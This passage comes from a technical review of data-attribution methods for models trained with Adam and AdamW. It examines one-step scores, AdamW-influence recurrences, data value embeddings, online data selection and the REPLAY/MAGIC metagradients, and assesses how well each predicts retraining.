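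The paper gets a linear formula by expanding $1/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon)$ around its previous value and dropping terms that contain the square or cube of the example's gradient. These terms are higher-order when the example is alone in its batch. In a larger batch, however, removing a small contribution $q$ from the batch gradient $g$ changes $g^2$ by about $2gq$, which is linear in $q$. The simplification therefore omits even the first-order part of the example's effect through the second moment.

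Adam's scaling also breaks the ghost shortcut, because it divides each gradient entry by its own divisor. But the division can be applied to the validation gradient instead. If *M* is a layer's validation gradient after this division, the example's score in that layer is proportional to $\delta^\top M a$, which can be computed without building any training example's gradient. On GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the paper reports 87.9 training examples per second with attribution and 92.4 without, at almost the same peak memory. When a separate gradient and Adam update were computed for each example, throughput fell to 25.6 examples per second and memory use was two and a half times as high.

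Other researchers have split Adam's update for different purposes. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes a model's internal features to separate components of the gradient and makes two small adjustments to make the Adam update separable. It then trains the model a second time, from the same starting point and with the data in the same order, and adds up each component's influence batch by batch.

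### What the correlations measure

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* reports correlations with several different targets:

| Correlation | What the paper compares |
|---|---|
| 0.058 | retraining-based Shapley values under SGD and under Adam |
| 0.999 | Adam-aware scores and the effects of explicit one-step Adam updates |
| 0.84 | SGD-based scores and the same one-step effects |
| 0.98 | linearised and full Adam-aware scores |
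| 0.75 | the same two scores in the first ten steps |
| about 0.11 | SGD-based scores and "true contributions" under Adam (abstract) |
| about 0.74 | SGD-based scores and actual utility changes (introduction) |

The main result is a correlation above 0.99 with "ground-truth marginal contributions", measured over one step. The correlation stayed above 0.96 for learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³. This shows that a first-order formula with Adam's scaling is accurate over a single small step, much as TracIn's correlation of 0.978 did for SGD. The test did not involve removing an example and training to the end.

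The two figures for the SGD-based score, 0.11 and 0.74, are harder to trace because no experiment in the paper reports either one. The 0.11 probably comes from a scatter plot that compares scores from two separate runs, one with SGD and one with Adam. If so, it measures how much the scores depend on the optimizer and is weak evidence of how badly the SGD formula does on an Adam run. The relevant test applied both formulas within one Adam run and gave 0.84. Over one step, then, the SGD-based score is clearly worse than the corrected one but still useful.

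The linearisation that makes the method fast adds its own error. The linearised scores agree closely with those from the full formula for most of training, but less closely at the start, where the rank correlation was still 0.85 on 50 examples. This may be because there is no second moment before the first step, so the frozen denominator consists of ε alone.

In a source identification test, the researchers trained the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 on 10,000 lines of Wikipedia text. They had another model rewrite a training line, used the result as the validation text, and checked where the original line ranked. For lightly edited copies, the original's average rank was 3.4 with the Adam-aware score and 166 with the SGD-based one. The average ranks were 6.6 and 150 for paraphrases, and 97 and 193 for heavy paraphrases.

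These differences are large, but the SGD formula doesn't always fail this test. In a similar experiment by Wang, Mittal and colleagues, the SGD-based score ranked the source first among about 320,000 texts for both a partial copy and a paraphrase. The source also isn't necessarily the text whose removal would matter most. BM25, a search method that only counts words, ranked the source first for the lightly edited copies without estimating influence.

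The pruning experiment used 5,000 film-review sentences and DistilBERT, a small language model. Removing the lowest-scoring examples before retraining with AdamW gave better accuracy than removing random ones:

| Share removed | AdamW: lowest scores | AdamW: random | SGD: lowest scores | SGD: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 82.3% | 77.1% |
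| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 71.2% | 67.6% |

The paper takes the lower accuracies on the right as a sign that SGD-based pruning is less stable. But random pruning was also much worse under SGD, so the optimizer explains most of the gap. Compared with random pruning, the SGD scores helped more in SGD training than the Adam scores did in AdamW training. At 20%, the advantage in AdamW training was about three of the 872 validation sentences. Showing that the correction matters would require comparing both kinds of score in AdamW training, which this experiment did not do.

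### What a frozen state leaves out

In a long run with β₁ = 0.9, momentum applies 90% of an example's gradient after the example's own step, by which time the validation gradient may have changed. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the denominator is fixed at 1 and the example's gradient is 1. The example moves the parameter by 0.01 at its own step. If the validation gradient is 1 at that step, the frozen score counts the example as lowering the loss by 0.01. If the validation gradient is then −0.2 while momentum applies the remaining 0.09 of movement, those later moves raise the loss by 0.018. The example therefore raises the loss by 0.008 overall, even though its score is positive.

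The second moment responds even more slowly. With β₂ = 0.999, the example's own step reflects only 0.1% of the total change that its gradient makes to *v* over time, so a one-step test misses almost all of the second-moment path's effect. In the paper's measurements, the median ratio of the first moment to the square root of the second soon settled around 0.01, which suggests that this path is weak in most coordinates, though it could still be strong in a few.

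Summing frozen scores over the whole run does not recover these effects, because each score starts from the moments and parameters of the actual run. Deng and colleagues carry the change in both moments forward from step to step, which requires a different derivation.

### Choosing the next batch

Fan and colleagues use one-step scores to decide which examples a model should train on next. Assuming a frozen optimizer state is more natural here, because the state is already set when the choice is made and is the same for every candidate. The choice still affects later training, and only a score computed over several steps could include those effects.

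OptiSelect draws twice as many candidates as a batch needs, scores them all and trains on half. If *O* is the optimizer's scaling with its state frozen, $g_V$ the validation gradient and *G* the average scaled gradient of the *k* candidates chosen so far, the score is

$$U(z)\approx\eta\,\langle O(g_z),\,g_V\rangle-\eta^2 k\,\langle O(g_z),\,G\rangle$$

The first term is the one-step score. The second term lowers the score of candidates that resemble those already chosen. It comes from a second-order expansion in which Fan and colleagues replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. They compute the validation gradient on 4,096 sequences from five reasoning and science benchmarks, but only once every 1,000 steps, so it can be well out of date.

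Each optimizer has its own *O*. For AdamW and AdEMAMix, a variant that adds a slower momentum, *O* divides by the square root of the second moment. For Sophia, it divides by an estimate of curvature. Lion keeps only the sign of a mixture of old momentum and new gradient. With momentum 1 and a mixing weight of 0.9, the mixture is 0.9 + 0.1*g*, whose sign changes only if the candidate's gradient *g* is below −9. Almost every candidate then gets the same score. This is accurate for the next step, because swapping one of these candidates for another wouldn't change it, but each candidate also affects later steps by changing the momentum.

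Fan and colleagues build their theory on this loss of contrast. If candidates' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, choosing the top half instead of a random half gains about 0.8σ per step, to first order. Optimizers that produce more widely spread scores should therefore benefit more from selection. In 15 training runs, the selected examples scored about 0.8 standard deviations above the candidate average, as predicted. This check uses only the scores, so it supports the assumption about their distribution but doesn't show that they predict loss accurately.

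The spread is also an imperfect guide to how good a ranking is. According to the theory, AdamW's spread is larger than SGD's at the same learning rate, but multiplying every score by 100 would also widen the spread without changing the ranking.

For the experiments, Fan and colleagues trained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters and measured loss on held-out questions from the same five benchmarks. The gains are reductions in that loss compared with ordinary training for the same number of steps:

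| Optimizer | Gain at 124M | Gain at 720M |
|---|---|---|
| AdEMAMix | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| AdamW | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| Sophia | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| D-Muon (a Muon variant) | −0.015 | 0.049 |

AdamW and AdEMAMix gained the most and Lion gained little or nothing, as the theory suggests. Sophia fits the theory less well, since it is grouped with AdamW but gained only about a quarter as much. Each setting was run with one random seed, so the smallest differences could be noise.

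For models trained with AdamW, scoring candidates with AdamW's own scaling worked best, while Sophia's or Lion's scaling hardly improved on no selection. AdamW's scaling also worked best for D-Muon. Together, these results suggest that dividing by the second moment helps selection whether or not it matches the optimizer.

Selection also takes extra compute, because the model runs forward and backward passes on two candidates for every one it trains on. Drawing more candidates increases the gain per step but, under the same normal model, the gain per candidate is highest with two candidates for each place in the batch, falling from 0.40σ at two to 0.32σ at four. Fan and colleagues drew two per place, and when they compared runs that had processed the same number of tokens, ordinary training still had lower loss and higher accuracy than selection with all five optimizers.

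## Can a removal be followed through every AdamW step?

A removal can be followed through every AdamW step to first order. Deng and colleagues track how the actual run differs from a replay without the example, both in the parameters and in each of Adam's two running averages. Their method, AdamW-influence, predicts the results of replays much better than a comparable SGD-based method. However, it is accurate only if the learning rate is low or the run has few steps left, and their replay tests all cover fewer than 100 updates.

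### Data value embeddings

AdamW-influence extends a method that Wang and colleagues built for SGD. Hara and colleagues had worked backwards from the gradient of one measurement, so every new test question needed another pass through the run. Wang and colleagues instead compute the part of the formula that doesn't depend on the question. With $q=\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s)/b$ for the example's share of the batch gradient at step *s*, it is

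$$e(z)=(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\eta_s q$$

This vector, called the example's data value embedding, is the predicted change in the final parameters if *z* is missing from step *s*. Its dot product with the gradient of any measurement gives a score.

To make this practical, they replace the Hessian at each step with a sum of gradient products:

$$H_t\approx\frac{1}{b}\sum_{z\in B_t}g_z g_z^\top$$

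where $g_z$ is the gradient of example *z*. Multiplying this matrix by a vector takes only dot products with gradients that training has already computed. Wang and colleagues treat it as a Gauss-Newton approximation, but the two matrices can differ a lot. Suppose a model predicts a single number *w* and has a squared-error loss of ½(*w* − *y*)². The curvature is always 1, while the squared gradient is 9 when the error is 3 and 0.01 when the error is 0.1. For classification, the two agree on average if the model's predicted probabilities are right. The approximation also has no negative curvature, so it misses pushes that grow during training for that reason.

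Each embedding has as many entries as the model has parameters, so Wang and colleagues compress the gradients with a random projection, which turns each gradient into a short list of random combinations of its entries. Dot products between the compressed vectors stay close to the originals. On Pythia-410M, they computed embeddings for 668 examples per second from gradients saved during training. LoGra, an influence function with compressed gradients, processed 42 per second because it has to recompute every gradient at the final model.

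On a small digit classifier trained with SGD, the embeddings had a high rank correlation with leave-one-out effects, while influence functions had a very weak correlation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't extend directly to Adam, and they use SGD as a proxy for it.

### Taking the example out of the gradient

Since a parameter shift can't replace a deletion under AdamW, Deng and colleagues change the batch gradient instead:

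$$g_s(u)=g_s-u\,q$$

At *u* = 0 this is the actual gradient, and at *u* = 1 the example is gone. Everything that happens from step *s* onwards now depends on *u*. The method computes slopes at *u* = 0 and uses them to estimate the effect of full removal. Let Δ*m* and Δ*v* be the slopes of Adam's running averages. At step *s* they are

$$\Delta m_s=-(1-\beta_1)\,q,\qquad \Delta v_s=-2(1-\beta_2)\,g_s\,q$$

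with all products taken coordinate by coordinate. The factor $2g_s$ comes from differentiating the squared gradient. Both changes then affect the parameter step, through the same two paths as before but with ε included:

$$\delta_{s+1}=-\eta_s\left[\frac{D_s\,\Delta m_s}{1-\beta_1^s}-\frac{S_s\,\Delta v_s}{1-\beta_2^s}\right]$$

$$D_s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_s}+\varepsilon},\qquad S_s=\frac{\hat m_s}{2\sqrt{\hat v_s}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_s}+\varepsilon)^2}$$

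*D* converts a change in the first moment into a change in the step, and *S* does the same for the second moment. Weight decay does not yet add to the difference between the two runs, because they still have the same parameters when step *s* begins.

Anyone implementing the method should follow the algorithm in Deng and colleagues' paper, which computes these quantities in the order above, rather than the paper's combined formula for δ. That formula omits the factors 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂, so at β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 it makes the first-moment part ten times too large and the second-moment part 1,000 times too large.

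### Three gaps that feed each other

After step *s* both runs use the same batches. Their gradients differ only because their parameters do, by about $H_t\delta_t$. The three gaps therefore develop as follows:

$$\Delta m_t=\beta_1\Delta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)H_t\delta_t$$

$$\Delta v_t=\beta_2\Delta v_{t-1}+2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\,(H_t\delta_t)$$

$$\delta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\delta_t-\eta_t\left[\frac{D_t\,\Delta m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}-\frac{S_t\,\Delta v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}\right]$$

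Take one coordinate with a learning rate of 0.1, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99, curvature 2 and no weight decay. The batch gradient is 1, and the example supplies 0.5 of it. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the batch gradient at 1 and the corrected moments at $\hat m=0.5$ and $\hat v=1$, and ignore ε and bias correction. Then *D* = 1 and *S* = 0.25, and the gaps are:

| After | Parameter gap δ | First-moment gap Δ*m* | Second-moment gap Δ*v* |
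|---|---|---|---|
| the example's own step | 0.0048 | −0.050 | −0.0100 |
| one more step | 0.0089 | −0.044 | −0.0097 |
| two more steps | 0.0125 | −0.038 | −0.0093 |

A one-step score accounts only for the parameter gap in the first row. Two steps later, the gap is 2.6 times as large, mostly because the first moment still lacks the removed example's gradient.

The equations are linear in the gaps, so one matrix can describe each step. Stack the gaps into a single vector $Z_t=(\delta_t,\Delta m_{t-1},\Delta v_{t-1})$, which is three times as long as the parameter list. Then $Z_{t+1}=A_tZ_t$, and Deng and colleagues split the matrix into two parts:

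$$A_t=M_t+R_tH_tP$$

To keep the formulas short, write $\tilde D_t=\eta_tD_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\tilde S_t=\eta_tS_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$. The first part turns the old gaps into

$$M_t:\ (\delta,\Delta m,\Delta v)\ \mapsto\ \big(\delta-\eta_t\lambda\,\delta-\beta_1\tilde D_t\,\Delta m+\beta_2\tilde S_t\,\Delta v,\ \ \beta_1\Delta m,\ \ \beta_2\Delta v\big)$$

and a change *h* in the batch gradient adds

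$$R_t:\ h\ \mapsto\ \big(2(1-\beta_2)\tilde S_t\,g_th-(1-\beta_1)\tilde D_t\,h,\ \ (1-\beta_1)h,\ \ 2(1-\beta_2)g_th\big)$$

$M_t$ contains no Hessian and describes how the gaps between the two runs would change if later gradients were the same in both. The gaps in the running averages would shrink, what remained of them would carry over into the parameters, and weight decay would shrink the parameter gap. The other part describes feedback through the loss. *P* selects the parameter gap, $H_t$ converts it into a change in the gradient, and $R_t$ applies that change to all three gaps.

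The recurrence reduces to the known formulas for SGD and momentum. With β₁ = 0, no weight decay, *D* = 1 and *S* = 0, it becomes the SGD formula, $\delta_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\delta_t$. With β₁ above zero and the other settings unchanged, it becomes the two-part recurrence for momentum. Setting only β₁ and β₂ to zero wouldn't give SGD, because $\hat v$ would then be the squared gradient and each step would depend only on the gradient's sign.

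Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, had already derived the momentum version, with weight decay added to the gradient. They estimate the effect of skipping a whole stage of training, such as one round of fine-tuning, by adding up the effects of its updates. On MNIST handwritten digits, their scores had an average correlation with retraining of 0.946, only slightly better than the 0.942 for data value embeddings. On a face classifier, their correlation for the last of three stages was 0.84, compared with 0.42 for the embeddings, though the embeddings did better for one stage on chest X-rays. When they skipped a full stage, they also reset the optimizer state for the next one, so these comparisons hardly test how momentum carries an effect from one stage into another.

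### One backward pass for all examples

Running the recurrence forwards would require a separate pass for every example. Deng and colleagues run it backwards, as Wang and colleagues do, with a matrix *W* that converts a set of gaps at one step into the predicted change in the final parameters:

1. Start at the end of training with $W=[\,I\;\;0\;\;0\,]$. The final measurement depends on the parameters but not on the running averages.
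2. For each example in the last batch, compute the three initial gaps and multiply them by *W*. The result is the example's embedding.
3. Update *W* to include the step just processed, using $W\leftarrow WM_t+(WR_t)H_tP$, with gradient products in place of $H_t$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the previous batch, and continue to the start of training.

An example's score is again the dot product of its embedding and the gradient of the measurement. For the last batch, *W* keeps only the parameter gap, so the score correctly leaves out the 90% of the gradient that momentum has not yet applied.

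*W* has three times as many columns as its SGD counterpart, so it needs three times the memory and each step takes three times the computation. The embeddings stay the same size. Neither method is possible at full scale. For GPT-2's 124 million parameters, *W* would have about 46 quadrillion entries.

**Masks instead of projections.** Random projection would shrink *W*, but it mixes coordinates, and Adam divides each coordinate by its own root second moment. Suppose the projection adds two entries. The gradients (1, 0.05) and (1.05, 0) then both become 1.05. If the root second moments are 1 and 0.01, Adam scales the original gradients to (1, 5) and (1.05, 0), whose entries add up to 6 and 1.05. No rule could recover both sums from 1.05 alone. A one-step score can avoid the problem by scaling before projecting, but a score that follows the run has to scale again at every step.

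Deng and colleagues therefore run the whole algorithm on only a random set of coordinates. Each retained coordinate keeps its own denominator, but the score loses all the information in the others. For the language models, they averaged the scores from ten masks, with a dimension of 512 for GPT-2 and 256 for Llama 3.2-1B. Even together, these masks include only a tiny part of the model. The library by Liu and colleagues now includes AdamW-influence and can compute the masked entries directly from a layer's inputs and error signals, without constructing the full gradient.

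The large matrix isn't necessary for a single measurement. The product $\nabla f^\top W$ is one row of 3*p* numbers for a model with *p* parameters, and it follows the same backward recurrence. Computing it takes one Hessian-vector product per step, with no mask and no gradient products. AdamW-influence needs its approximations to score any later measurement without another pass through the run.

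### Examples that appear more than once

AdamW-influence estimates the effect of dropping an example from one update. For a run with several epochs, Wang and colleagues add up the embeddings from all the example's appearances, but this sum contains an error. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution* that dropping the example again in the second epoch also removes its Hessian from that batch, so the gap between the parameters trained with and without the example should evolve under the curvature of the other examples.

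For a batch of two examples, each with curvature 2, and a learning rate of 0.1, the ordinary SGD factor is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. If one example is removed and the update still divides by two, the factor is 0.9. Shi and colleagues add this correction each time the removed example reappears.

The correction differs for every example, so a single backward matrix no longer works for all of them. Each example needs its own vector, which raises the number of Hessian-vector products per step from one to about the size of the dataset. Shi and colleagues compared the methods on 400 training examples at a time. For small neural networks on clean data, rank agreement with retraining rose only slightly, from 0.401 to 0.406 on MNIST and from 0.225 to 0.263 on newsgroup posts.

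The correction also improved data value embeddings in a preliminary 32-epoch MNIST test, from 0.666 to 0.701. TracIn, which cannot follow an effect through later steps, fell from 0.817 after four epochs to −0.148 after 32. For Adam, Shi and colleagues tested the correction only on a score based on the one-step LESS formula, in a four-epoch run. It raised the overlap with the true top 30% from 0.184 to 0.206 but left the top-10% overlap at 0.039.

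### How well do the scores match replayed runs?

Deng and colleagues compared AdamW-influence with data value embeddings on AdamW runs. They used TSLOO replays and averaged the rank correlations over 500 validation examples for the image classifiers and 256 for the language models. The two MNIST classifiers were a small fully connected network (MLP) and a convolutional one (CNN). GPT-2 continued training on Wikipedia text, and Llama 3.2-1B learned to follow instructions. The table gives results for the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison:

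| Model | Updates | Dropped examples | Learning rate | SGD-based score | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 78 | 200 | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| MLP | 78 | 200 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| CNN | 78 | 200 | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| CNN | 78 | 200 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 48 | 50 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 48 | 50 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 64 | 50 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
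| Llama 3.2-1B | 64 | 50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence was better in every setting. Its gains matter most in practice on the language models, where the ranking goes from weak to useful at the lowest learning rates. For the CNN at 10⁻³, even the corrected score is nearly useless.

The reverse test is the best evidence that the gains come from matching the score to the optimizer. On models trained with plain SGD, the SGD-based score did better. At a learning rate of 10⁻³ on the CNN, it reached 0.808, while AdamW-influence reached only 0.036. If AdamW-influence ranked examples better regardless of the optimizer, it should have scored higher here too.

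Deng and colleagues compared only these two methods, so it is unclear which part of the AdamW correction matters most. A score with momentum and a fixed denominator might achieve most of the gain, since the second-moment path seems weak in most coordinates. It would also be simpler, tracking two gaps instead of three.

The best correlations come from runs in which the parameters hardly move. With the settings for the image classifiers, AdamW moves each parameter by at most about one learning rate per step, so 78 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁵ can change a parameter by no more than about 0.0008, apart from weight decay. In the Llama runs, the average learning rate was only about a third of the stated one, because the schedule raises the rate over 100 steps and the runs end after 64. These runs also used gradient clipping, which the formula does not include.

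Longer training made the scores worse at high learning rates. Increasing the GPT-2 training data from 512 to 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens doubled the number of updates from 48 to 96. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the correlation for AdamW-influence fell from 0.672 to 0.327. At 10⁻⁵, it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

A lower learning rate doesn't remove every error. At 10⁻⁶ the MLP reached 0.948, but the CNN stayed at 0.767. Deng and colleagues used a mask for the CNN, so the missing coordinates may limit its score. Rounding errors in the replays could also contribute, because the effects are tiny at such a low learning rate.

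### Where the remaining error comes from

Deng and colleagues divide the errors in a score into three levels:

- A configuration-level error occurs when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used. Optimizer mismatch belongs here, as would a wrong batch order or learning-rate schedule.
- An algorithm-level error comes from approximations in the method, such as using slopes to predict a complete removal.
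- A system-level error comes from rounding and nondeterministic hardware, which also affect the replay itself.

To measure each source of error on the MLP, the researchers split the absolute error of the SGD-based score into three terms. The share due to optimizer mismatch is the drop in absolute error after switching to AdamW-influence. The algorithm-level share is the error in the predicted change of the final parameters, multiplied by the validation gradient. The remainder combines higher-order effects on the loss with hardware noise.

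Once the optimizer was corrected, the overwhelming majority of the remaining error was in the predicted parameter change. Optimizer mismatch accounted for a larger share of the error at low learning rates and near the end of the run. At high learning rates and early steps, the other approximations are so inaccurate that correcting the optimizer can't produce a good score, which explains the poor result for the CNN at a learning rate of 10⁻³.

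Deng and colleagues attribute the error in the parameter change to the first-order approximation. But they compute the prediction with gradient products in place of the Hessian, so the measured error also includes any error from that substitution. Comparing the prediction with the exact derivative of the same run could separate the two causes, which their experiment can't do.

**Learning rate and horizon.** The estimate is exact for an infinitesimal change in the example's weight, but for a real removal, each later step adds some error. A higher learning rate makes each error larger, and a longer horizon adds more errors. In the image classifiers, the error in the predicted parameter change grew with the learning rate and was smaller for examples used closer to the end of training. Near the end of the run, the estimate ranked examples within the same batch almost perfectly at all three learning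 rates tested. Zhang and colleagues' error bound for momentum also depends on both factors, growing exponentially with the product of the learning rate and the number of remaining steps.

Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, use the same three-part state to study what one unusual minibatch does to later losses. They separate the error into pieces, starting with the way the change enters the optimizer. If the batch gradient changes by ξ, the second moment changes by exactly

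$$(1-\beta_2)\,(2g\,\xi+\xi^2)$$

AdamW-influence drops the ξ² term. In the numerical example above, *g* = 1 and ξ = −0.5, so the linear part is −1 and the full bracket is −0.75. The estimate therefore overstates the second-moment change by a third, before any later step. This error is usually minor in a large batch, because one example is a small part of the gradient.

The other errors arise as the change passes through later steps. The Hessian changes as the two runs separate. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the gap between the runs can also switch a unit on or off in one run but not the other. The gradient then jumps, and no derivative taken along the original run can predict the jump.

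Liu and Li also show that the effect can grow for a while even in a system that eventually settles down. Suppose a change is stored only in the first moment, so it doesn't affect the parameters until the next update. If 95% of a parameter gap would survive one step and β₁ is 0.9, the gap after two updates is 0.95 + 0.9 = 1.85 times the gap after one. A short horizon can therefore miss the peak of an effect.

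*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies a similar Adam recurrence to language models with 77 million and 1.5 billion parameters. It compares an unchanged copy of the model with one that starts with a tiny change to the parameters or to one of Adam's moments. It uses the recurrence only as a local probe at each checkpoint, for three steps on the smaller model and one on the larger. Over longer periods, it trains both copies on the same batches and measures how far they separate, because nonlinear effects alter the response as the copies move apart.

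**An estimate of the error.** Deng and colleagues also derived a formula for which scores are likely to be wrong, without any retraining. At step *t*, the new error in coordinate *i* has a size of roughly

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|\delta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}+\frac{[H_t\delta_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right)$$

The left-hand term comes from changes in the loss's curvature and would be present even without Adam. The right-hand term comes from the squared gradient in Adam's second moment. Adding up these errors over the remaining steps gives the error proxy. Computing the proxy takes one more Hessian-vector product per step than AdamW-influence does.

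On the two image classifiers, at two learning rates each, the proxy had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the size of the actual error, and each test covered all 4,992 training examples. Some of this agreement must come from timing, because the proxy adds up more steps for early examples, which also have larger errors. The proxy also grows with the size of the predicted parameter change, a simpler indicator that Deng and colleagues don't compare it with. Because the proxy approximates the size of an error but not its direction, it can flag doubtful scores without being able to correct them.

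Both terms in the formula are quadratic in the gap, so removing ten examples that push the parameters in the same direction would make the predicted effect ten times as large and the error about 100 times as large. Deng and colleagues tested only single-example removals, so their correlations don't show how well AdamW-influence would predict the effect of removing such a group.

### How far ahead should data selection look?

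If errors build up over the horizon, a score that looks only a few steps ahead may select better data than one that follows the full run. Deng and colleagues tested this by choosing each batch from a larger group of candidates. The score for candidate *z* at step *t* is

$$\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\delta_{t+K+1}(z)$$

where δ is the predicted parameter gap *K* steps after the candidate's own update. A positive score means that leaving the candidate out would raise the validation loss, so the model trains on the candidates with the highest scores. With *K* = 0 this is a one-step score, close to those that Fan and colleagues compute with the optimizer state frozen. A horizon equal to all remaining steps corresponds to offline selection, which scores the data after a complete run and then trains again from scratch.

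For any *K* above zero, the score depends on future batches, which haven't been selected yet. The published pseudocode doesn't specify which batches to use for the look-ahead.

In the MNIST test with the MLP, Deng and colleagues tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25. The best horizon was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. This fits the error analysis, since smaller steps keep the estimate accurate for longer. At the lowest learning rate, the best horizon was also the longest they tried, so a longer one might have done better.

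They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 1% of Tulu3, a collection of instruction data, and selected examples for TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering task. Some runs updated all the weights and others used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead. The table shows perplexity on the test set, where lower is better:

| Selection method | All weights, 50% kept | All weights, 80% kept | LoRA, 50% kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
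|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD-based score, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Online AdamW-influence, with a horizon of two steps, had the lowest perplexity in every column. With all the weights updated and 50% of the candidates kept, its lead over the online SGD-based score was clearly larger than the variation between runs. With LoRA at 50%, the lead was smaller, and the two scores' ranges (one standard deviation either way) just touched. At 80%, some differences were too small to matter, such as 1.933 against 1.939. The comparison omits random selection and training on all the data, so it ranks the scoring methods but doesn't show how much selection itself helps.

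Online selection uses the current model at every step, while offline selection uses scores from a different run, whose model was trained on different data. Either difference could explain online selection's advantage, so comparing the two is also not a clean test of the horizon. Varying *K* within online selection, as in the MNIST test, isolates the horizon better, but Deng and colleagues report that sweep across learning rates only for the small image classifier.

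## Does exact differentiation through training give faithful scores?

Software can differentiate the optimizer's code, so the resulting slope includes momentum, Adam's scaling, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. This removes optimizer mismatch. Exact slopes often predict the results of retraining almost perfectly over a few hundred updates, but they failed over two full pretraining runs of a small language model.

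### Metagradients and REPLAY

A metagradient is the derivative of a final measurement with respect to a choice made before training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that computes metagradients for large training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC method uses REPLAY to compute the metagradient with respect to the weights of the training examples. Each entry is the derivative of the measurement with respect to one example's weight, which the other gradient-based scores approximate.

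Let $s_t$ be the optimizer's full state at step *t*. For Adam, it contains the parameters and both running averages. Let *w* be the list of example weights and $h_t$ the update, so that $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$. REPLAY starts at the end of training with $\Delta_T$, the derivative of the measurement with respect to the final state, and works backwards:

$$\beta_t=\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}\Big)^{\!\top}\Delta_{t+1},\qquad \Delta_t=\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\Delta_{t+1}$$

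$\beta_t$ is the effect of the example weights through step *t*, and $\Delta_t$ is the sensitivity of the final measurement to the state at that step. The metagradient is the sum of all the $\beta_t$.

In the earlier one-parameter SGD case (learning rate 0.1, curvature 2, example gradient 1), if the measurement is the parameter itself, the sensitivity starts at 1. Each step backwards multiplies it by 0.8, so after three steps it is 0.512. The example's slope is −0.1 × 0.512 = −0.0512, so lowering its weight from 1 to 0 raises the parameter by 0.0512. Following the removal forwards gave the same gap.

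For AdamW, REPLAY carries 3*p* numbers backwards, where *p* is the number of parameters. This is as many as the single-measurement version of Deng and colleagues' recurrence carries. REPLAY uses the true Hessian and every coordinate, with no gradient products or masks. It needs no new derivation for a new optimizer, as long as the optimizer's update is differentiable. For example, Muon's update has no coordinate-wise correction and consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which software can differentiate directly.

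### Recovering the states in reverse order

The backward pass needs the optimizer's states in reverse order. For a model with 86 million parameters, one AdamW state takes about 1 gigabyte in 32-bit precision, so storing every state of a 30,518-step run would take about 31 terabytes. Keeping only the initial state and retraining from it to recover each later one would take about 466 million training steps.

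REPLAY avoids both extremes with a tree of checkpoints. It divides the run into *k* stretches and saves the state at the start of each, then subdivides only the stretch it is about to process. With eight steps and *k* = 2, it saves states 0, 4, 6 and 7 during the forward run. Working backward, it processes states 7 and 6 from storage, retrains one step from state 4 to recover state 5, and processes states 5 and 4. It then returns to state 0 and repeats the procedure for the first four steps.

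Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that computing a metagradient for a run of *T* steps takes about *T* + *T* log *T* training steps in total, with storage proportional to log *T*. A larger *k* reduces retraining but requires more storage. In practice, one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

The library by Quirke and colleagues adds a scheme whose computation grows linearly with *T* and whose storage grows with the square root of *T*. One way to achieve this in the 30,518-step run is to save every 175th state, then rerun each stretch of 175 steps once, keeping its states until the backward pass has used them.

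Retraining has to reproduce the original states. This requires the training data in its original order and software that controls hardware nondeterminism, which also affects replay tests. Users of open models released only as a final checkpoint, such as Llama and Qwen, can therefore apply MAGIC only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC in three settings, always keeping the run's random choices fixed:

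- They trained ResNet-9, an image classifier, on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 600 steps of SGD with momentum.
- They fine-tuned GPT-2 with Adam on 4,608 Wikipedia passages for four epochs.
- They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, with Adam and LoRA on about 300,000 instruction examples, and measured its loss on MMLU questions.

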